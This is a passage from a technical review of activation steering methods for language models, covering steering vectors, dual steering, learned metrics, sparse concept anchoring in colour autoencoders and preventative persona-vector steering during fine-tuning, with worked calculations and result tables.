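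Tan and colleagues found the same problem in 2024 with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises their results. Part of the unreliability came from the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", which is unrelated to how a concept is laid out in the latent space. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other. Vectors carried over best to new prompts when the model already showed the behaviour without steering.

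A steering vector is the average of the differences between matching examples with and without a trait. The 2025 paper also found that when these differences point in similar directions, the vector tends to work well and backfires less often.

A short calculation explains why. Suppose all the differences have length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is $c$. With many pairs, the squared length of their average is close to $c$, so the typical cosine between a single difference and the average is

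$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c}} = \sqrt{c}.$$

If $c$ is 0.25, the steering vector is typically 60° away from the change a given example needs. If $c$ is 0.04, it is typically 78° away, so most of each step goes in an irrelevant direction.

This is useful because one can compute $c$ before steering. But one can't tell the concept's shape from a low value. The differences might follow a curve, as they do on the weekday circle, or the examples might have little in common.

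### What prompting does to activations

Since prompting did so well in AxBench, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined what it does inside a model. They ran the same answer through the model twice, once with a steering instruction in the prompt and once without. The difference between a token's two activations is the instruction's effect on that token. In Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed some tokens' activations a lot and others hardly at all.

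A fixed vector can't reproduce this pattern because it adds the same amount at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement keeps a single direction $z$ but computes the amount from the activation $x$ itself:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w^\top x + b)\, z.$$

The method leaves the activation unchanged when $w^\top x + b$ is −1 and adds $2\alpha z$ when it is 2. Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $z$ either to make the steered activations resemble those that a successful prompt produces or to make the model more likely to give the prompted answer.

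Heyman and Vandeputte report that this method outperforms earlier kinds of activation steering on three benchmarks and compares favourably with prompting on two of them, including AxBench. The method learns from prompted answers, so it needs a prompt that works. They acknowledge that one direction isn't enough to represent every instruction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the context.

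Varying the steering strength requires some knowledge of where ordinary activations lie, and mistakes can damage the model's abilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests StTP, which steers only tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary. StTP largely preserved the abilities of Llama 3.3 70B when steering it toward compassion, but steering it toward honesty lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 points. Neutral text lay on the "dishonest" side of the boundary, so the method steered tokens that needed no correction.

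Steering can also work better than prompting. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to make models judge an argument's logic whether or not they find its conclusion believable. The scores below measure accuracy with a penalty for being swayed by believability.

| Model and language | Steering | Fine-tuning | Prompting to reason in steps |
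|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, English | 95.0 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, languages with little training text | 65.3 | 70.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, English | 98.3 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, languages with little training text | 76.6 | 77.0 | 53.6 |

The two results don't contradict each other, because the prompt in this comparison asked for step-by-step reasoning, whereas AxBench's prompts asked directly for the concept. The text stayed fluent at steering strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 but deteriorated significantly from 0.8 upwards. Performance on factual questions also fell sharply, because the steering suppressed the content needed to answer them.

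### Why a flat approximation often suffices

Steering in a straight line can work well even if activations lie along curves, because a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. On a circle of radius 1, a straight line between two points 0.2 apart along the arc stays within 0.005 of the arc, but the gap reaches 0.46 if the points are 2 apart.

Many tasks also need only the right endpoint, and the straight and curved routes in the manifold steering experiments had the same endpoint. Someone who wants answers in French instead of English doesn't need the states in between. The logic task is similar, because the model only has to choose between two verdicts.

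The endpoint doesn't have to be exact either. A vector works if it lands anywhere in the right one of the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues describe, but one that is too long will pass through the region and out the other side.

These reasons don't apply when someone wants a particular amount of change over a long distance, such as raising an age by thirty years, or when the vector also changes unintended concepts.

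### Limiting side effects with dual steering

Park and colleagues derived a geometry for softmax outputs and used it to design a steering method that limits side effects. The method starts from a linear probe with coefficients $\beta$ that detects a concept in the context vector $\lambda$. Measured by Euclidean distance, adding a multiple of $\beta$ to $\lambda$ is the shortest way to reach a given probe score. But a short step in $\lambda$ can shift a lot of probability to words unrelated to the concept.

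Dual steering instead looks for the context vector that reaches the same probe score with the smallest change in the output probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original probabilities and the new ones is

$$\psi(\lambda) - \psi(\lambda_0) - \phi(\lambda_0)^\top(\lambda - \lambda_0),$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the original context vector and $\phi(\lambda)$ is the expected output vector, the average of the tokens' output vectors weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of this divergence is $\phi(\lambda) - \phi(\lambda_0)$. At the smallest divergence for a given probe score, the gradient must be parallel to $\beta$, so

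$$\phi(\lambda) = \phi(\lambda_0) + t\beta.$$

Dual steering therefore adds the probe's coefficients to the expected output vector, while the ordinary method adds them to the context vector.

An example with three words shows how much this can matter. Suppose that after "He is my", a model gives "father" a probability of 60%, "mother" 10% and "friend" 30%. The output vectors are (1, 0) for "father", (0, 1) for "mother" and (−1, 0) for "friend". A probe with coefficients (−1, 1) measures the odds of "mother" against "father". The goal is to make "mother" nine times as likely as "father".

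| | Father | Mother | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Coefficients added to the context vector | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| Dual steering | 7% | 63% | 30% |

Both methods reach the nine-to-one ratio. Ordinary steering raises the scores of "mother" and "friend" equally, since their vectors extend equally far in the direction (−1, 1). Most of the probability then goes to "friend", which was more likely than "mother" to begin with. Dual steering only moves probability from "father" to "mother". If the vector for "friend" were (−1, −1), ordinary steering would leave that word's probability at 27%, and there would be little reason to use a more complicated method.

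Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma 3 4B and on MetaCLIP 2, an image-and-text model like CLIP. In one test, they steered Gemma from plain verbs to third-person forms after a phrase ending "to build and". Ordinary steering moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When they used ordinary steering to move MetaCLIP from "cat" to "dog", the best match partway through was a picture of a cat and a dog together.

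The method needs far more computation than adding a vector. The expected output vector can't leave the region that the tokens' output vectors enclose, so Park and colleagues take many small steps and solve a system of equations at each one. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and 2,500 dimensions, the 20 rounds of calculation they suggest would take on the order of ten billion multiplications per step. They also have to add a correction when the model assigns nearly all its probability to a few words. If it assigns probability only to "father" and "uncle", for instance, its current probabilities contain no information about the direction from "father" to "mother".

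Park and colleagues report that dual steering preserved unrelated concepts better overall than the ordinary method. For several concepts, however, the ordinary method also kept the change in unrelated probabilities small when they steered with the difference between average context vectors, the usual kind of steering vector. In those cases, dual steering's remaining advantage was that it better preserved the ranking of the unrelated outputs. Its benefits are therefore clearest when the alternative performs poorly. The guarantee also requires a probe that stays accurate far from its training examples, and they tested only the last layer.

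### Steering without labelled averages

Steering along a fitted curve requires labelled averages and a choice between a loop and an open curve. Oozeer and colleagues replaced both with a small network, called an encoder, that learns distances between outputs. The encoder is a substitute for the pullback metric that takes less computation, and steering follows the shortest paths under the learned distances. Researchers call such methods Riemannian because they use a metric that can vary from place to place.

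For weekdays, they also computed the pullback metric itself. Its paths differed from the encoder's by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. Each took about three minutes of GPU time, compared with thirty seconds for the encoder's. The encoder is therefore a good substitute on that task. They didn't check this on tasks with more answers, where the method had trouble.

| Task | Possible answers | Energy, learned metric | Energy, better baseline | Target probability at the end, learned metric | Target probability at the end, baselines |
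|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.009 | 0.101 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Months | 12 | 0.046 | 0.112 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Letters | 22 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.531 | 0.188 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

The baselines are the straight line and the fitted curve. Lower energy means more natural outputs. The learned metric did worst on ages, where its path passed through only 14% of the expected intermediate answers, compared with 95% for the fitted curve.

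Oozeer and colleagues emphasise that their method always puts more probability on the target than the baselines do, but the difference at the end of the path is probably due to how they inserted the activations. Every path in the comparison ends at the target's average activation, so the path itself can't cause that difference. They report that they replaced all 4,096 numbers when using the learned metric, but only the part within 64 principal components when using the baselines, keeping the rest from the original prompt.

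The same asymmetry casts doubt on the results for naturalness. On the weekday task, the baselines produced a weekday as the most probable token at only 4% to 5% of points. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of curve moved probability steadily from day to day. Oozeer and colleagues also found that versions of the encoder that worked within the 64 components failed to steer the model in every weekday and month setting they tried. The experiment lacks a control in which a straight line replaces the whole activation. Until someone runs that control, the results are better evidence for replacing whole activations than for following a learned metric.

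Oozeer and colleagues call the method label-free, but someone still has to supply a target activation and the list of possible answers.

### Fixing a concept's place during training

One can choose where a concept should go and train the model to put it there, instead of searching for it in a finished model. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) tests this with small autoencoders that compress colours. Each autoencoder takes the amounts of red, green and blue as input and encodes them as a vector of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1.

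They wanted the colour red to lie at (1, 0, 0, 0). For a code $z$ with the label "red", they added a penalty of

$$1 - z \cdot v, \qquad v = (1, 0, 0, 0),$$

which is zero when the code is exactly in place. Only about 83 of 96,064 training examples had this label, or 0.09%. A second penalty kept the codes from crowding together. It raises the cosine between two codes to the power of 100, so a cosine of 0.99 adds 0.37 and a cosine of 0.9 adds practically nothing. In some networks they also drew vivid colours towards the plane of the first two numbers, where the hues formed a colour wheel.

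They then tried to remove red in two ways. While the network runs, suppression subtracts the part of each code that points in the red direction. Weight ablation permanently sets the weights for the first number to zero. The table gives the mean squared error each method added.

| Colour | Suppression | Weight ablation | Weight ablation with red isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
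| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The error for red would be 0.25 if the network output medium grey, and 0.33 on average if it output a random colour. Both methods removed red, but weight ablation also damaged cyan. Cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel, so its code relies on the same number with a negative sign.

To prevent this, Fraser and Wielopolski trained networks with a fifth number and pushed all colours away from the first number, to reserve it for red. According to their conference slides, the push is strong early in training, to clear the region while the space is still easy to reshape, and weaker later, so that red can be placed there.

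The errors in the table come from the most selective of the best networks rather than a typical one. Each experiment used 60 trained networks, and all 60 put red in the intended place, but weight ablation was much less consistent than suppression. On a scale where 1 means the damage depends entirely on a colour's similarity to red, suppression averaged 0.95 with a spread of 0.02, and ablation of an isolated red averaged 0.86 with a spread of 0.15.

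These networks are much simpler than a language model. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, a forum post about earlier experiments in the same project, notes that colour already has a simple geometry and that the networks had only a few hundred weights. People would also disagree more about which passages are deceptive than about which colours are red. A transformer's residual stream might also carry the concept around the anchored layer. Fraser and Wielopolski add that anchoring many concepts at once could make training difficult, and they propose a model the size of GPT-2 as a longer-term test.

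### Steering during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to monitor and control a model's character traits. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically collects activations associated with it. The persona vector is the usual difference of averages, taken from the layer where steering with it has the strongest effect. Subtracting the vector from a trained model's activations suppresses the trait.

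The vector can also prevent a trait from developing. If a set of training examples would make a model more sycophantic, developers can add the sycophancy vector to its activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. Because the vector already shifts the activations toward sycophancy, training builds less of that shift into the weights.

A model with one adjustable number makes the logic clear. Let $s$ be the shift along the trait's direction that fine-tuning builds into the weights, $a$ the amount of the vector that one adds during training, and $T$ the total shift that fits the examples best. Training minimises $(s + a - T)^2$ and so arrives at

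$$s = T - a.$$

If $T$ is 3, ordinary fine-tuning shifts the model by 3. Adding 3 during training leaves no shift, and adding 5 leaves a shift of −2, towards the opposite trait. If the examples don't call for the trait at all, $T$ is zero, and adding 3 produces a shift of −3. The method therefore requires a fair estimate of how far, and in which direction, the examples would push the model.

A real network has many other ways to fit its examples. It could learn the trait along a direction that the persona vector doesn't cover, and then adding the vector would not prevent the change. It could also learn something useful along the same direction as the vector, and adding the vector might interfere with that. Both problems depend on whether the trait corresponds to one straight direction and whether that direction keeps its meaning while the weights change.

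### Why timing matters

Anchoring and preventative steering both combine the neutral and structured views. An untrained colour network's latent space is neutral in that red doesn't have to be at (1, 0, 0, 0), and another position would probably have worked as well. But once the decoder has learned to read red from that position, moving red would mean retraining the decoder too. Preventative steering similarly treats a model's character as something training can shape, but relies on a direction the model already has.

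The advice is to shape the space while it forms, when less depends on it. Fraser and Wielopolski support this with earlier research on critical periods, which found that networks become less malleable early in training and that their connections are hard to reshape later. The advice also fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that the order in which a network learns features affects how much variance each one gets. But neither the colour experiments nor the explanation of persona vectors compares the effort needed to act early with the effort needed to act late. One could compare them by adding the anchoring penalty to some colour networks at the start of training and to others halfway through, then counting the labels and steps each group needs.

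### Choosing a method

The right method depends mostly on the kind of change someone wants. Prompting is a sensible first choice for most changes of endpoint because it did best in AxBench and doesn't require knowing the geometry. The table covers cases where people want to work with the activations or weights.

| Situation | Method | What one has to know about the geometry | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
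| Change of endpoint, such as French instead of English | A fixed steering vector, or dual steering at the last layer if side effects matter | A direction that most examples share, and a range of strengths that works | Many inputs move the wrong way, unrelated words gain probability, or general ability drops |
| Graded change, such as raising an age by thirty years | Steering along a fitted curve, or along shortest paths under a learned metric | The order of the values and whether they form a loop, or else a list of possible answers | The output skips values or contains unrelated words partway |
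| Lasting change | Fine-tuning, with a persona vector added during training if the examples would cause an unwanted shift | The direction of the unwanted shift and its approximate size | The old behaviour returns after further training, as elasticity would predict, or the model shifts towards the opposite trait |
| Concept known before training | Sparse concept anchoring, so far only in small colour networks | Which directions to reserve, and which other concepts might use them | Removing the concept damages another one, as with red and cyan |
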